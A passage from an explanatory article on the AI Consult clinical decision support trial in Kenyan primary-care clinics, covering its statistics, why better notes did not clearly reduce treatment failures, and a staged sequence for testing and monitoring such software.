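This can happen when some clinics have more failures than others and the two groups are spread unevenly among them. In the trial, the Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with AI Consult and 401 without, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

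| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI Consult does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic with more failures. The adjustment removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic. The uneven split is a likely reason for the reversal in the trial, but we can't confirm it because the published figures don't include the number of failures at each clinic. A future trial could avoid the problem by dividing the officers evenly within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study.

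Neither figure shows an effect. The raw odds ratio is about 1.08, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.81 to 1.43, and accounting for similarities between patients of the same officer would widen that interval. The adjusted interval also includes 1. In absolute terms, it ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, and a modest benefit is possible.

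Six Kenyan family doctors also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and clearly preferred those written with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. Narrower measures changed little. For example, officers handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

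The doctors then reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. In the earlier compliance calculation, *c* would be between 0.2 and 0.77, depending on how partial compliance counts. The doctors judged 72% of the officers' responses unjustified, probably because officers often did not fully follow sound advice.

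### Why better notes didn't clearly help patients

Treatment failures were too rare for a trial of this size to reliably detect a modest reduction. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice. If AI Consult cut failures by about a quarter, as the adjusted figure suggests, the trial had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

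A rough calculation shows that the trial and the 2025 study are compatible. In visits without AI Consult, the doctors found treatment errors about 57% of the time, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients. Even if every failure resulted from an error, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. AI Consult prevented treatment errors in about 7% of visits. If those errors were as likely as the rest to lead to a failure, it would prevent about 2.5 failures per 1,000 patients, which is well within the trial's range.

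Detecting such a small difference would take about 140,000 patients, using the trial's allowance for similarities between patients seen by the same officer. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, gives a figure of 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

Good baseline care is a weaker explanation. Penda audits its officers and gives them regular feedback, which leaves less to improve, but doctors still found errors in a large share of visits. Many patients probably recovered despite the errors. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with common conditions, some of which get better on their own.

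A clinic can do more about partial adherence than about the other explanations. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, whereas the fall in the "left in red" rate a few weeks earlier came with coaching. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in largely the same clinics. If the researchers assigned the officers to groups again, many in the control group had just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult and may have kept what they learned, which would have made the two groups more alike.

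Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. NPR describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow alert. The officer listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Finding such a defect early may matter greatly, but it would probably not change whether treatment fails within two weeks.

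Current models are much better than GPT-4o, but they may not improve the red alerts much because most of those were already sound. They could help more with the errors that GPT-4o marked green.

The trial's evidence on safety is also limited. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the software. Agweyu and colleagues call AI Consult safe in their summary but acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms.

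### A test sequence with stopping rules

Many systems never reach a live test. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found that 76% used old records and 64% reported only technical performance.

In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) propose that a clinic choose in advance what to monitor at each stage, who is responsible, what result requires action and what that action will be. Nobody has yet tested whether their scheme prevents harm. They say each clinic has to set its own limits, and those in the following sequence are examples for the memory clinic, whose senior has room for eight of its 40 weekly patients.

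**1. Replay on records.** The clinic has already done this as part of training. It shouldn't continue if the intermediary did no better than the juniors alone, made more than eight requests a week or increased errors for any group of patients. Good results on records don't guarantee good results in practice. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reports that some systems performed worse when researchers tested them prospectively at several sites.

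**2. Silent running.** The software then runs for about two months without showing its output. The senior examines a random sample of patients, including some for whom the junior and the model agree, to look for errors that both made. If there are more requests than the senior can handle, or the software would have interrupted the juniors more often than they could tolerate, the clinic should adjust the thresholds and restart this stage. It should also fix any delays that make data arrive too late for the software to use.

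**3. Staged release.** Two juniors start using the software, and the senior examines every patient for whom it proposes a different diagnosis. If the clinic can tolerate harmful advice in 2% of proposals, it could pause the software when three or more of the first 50 are harmful. Under this rule, the clinic would wrongly pause a system with a true rate of 2% about 8% of the time, and would correctly pause one with a rate of 7.8%, like the first AI Consult, about 76% of the time. The clinic should also pause if proposals lead juniors to replace more right diagnoses than wrong ones.

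*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* describes a supervised release in rural Kenyan newborn units, where 50 trained staff at four facilities used a language-model system for 550 newborns. Independent experts rated 75% of its recommendations correct and 15% partly correct, and the remaining 10% are a good reason to keep the supervision.

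**4. Randomised trial.** Once the software is stable and the staff know how to use it, the clinic can measure its effect. Suppose juniors misdiagnose 20% of patients and the clinic hopes the software will reduce this to 14%. With the same allowance for clustering as in the Kenyan trial, the trial would need about 1,800 patients who also have a senior's diagnosis. At eight examinations a week, that would take more than four years, so several clinics would have to work together.

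An independent board should review the results at set times. The board for the Kenyan trial reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping, but the trial had no formal rule for stopping early because of a benefit. Such a rule has to be strict because, if the software has no effect, five looks at the data with the usual 5% threshold will produce a false positive about 14% of the time. Weaker evidence should be enough to stop for harm. The researchers should also decide beforehand how large an increase in harm they need to rule out, as researchers did for interval cancers in the MASAI screening trial.

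**5. Monitoring.** After the trial, the senior continues to examine a small random sample. The clinic should switch off the advice the same day if it contributes to serious harm, and staff should practise working without it. Penda designed AI Consult so that another model can easily replace GPT-4o. A new model may raise alerts more or less often, even with the same prompt. Before changing the model or the prompt, the clinic should therefore test the new version on old records and run it silently alongside the current one.

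### What to measure

A clinic needs separate measures for each part of the system, because a single accuracy figure won't show what to fix.

| Part | What to measure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Errors before seeing advice; how often they follow right and wrong advice; time per visit | Learning, loss of skill, automation bias or ignored advice |
| Model | Calibration; errors by patient group; harmful suggestions; errors in cases it considers safe | Whether the model's outputs are good enough to act on |
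| Intermediary | Mistakes it accepts; needless interruptions; requests per week; response time; "left in red" rate | Whether thresholds and timing suit the clinic |
| Whole system | Wrong final diagnoses; serious harm per 1,000 visits; waiting time for the senior; patients' health months later; total cost | Whether patients are better off, and at what price |

Some easily collected measures can mislead. In the first version of AI Consult, officers gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, although most of the consultations that doctors later reviewed had led to no change.

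Cost figures can be too narrow. In the trial, the language model cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. That comparison leaves out engineering, training and the officers' time, so it doesn't show whether the system saved money overall.

Patients' behaviour can be misleading too. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they expected. A clinic that counted only how many patients went elsewhere could therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.
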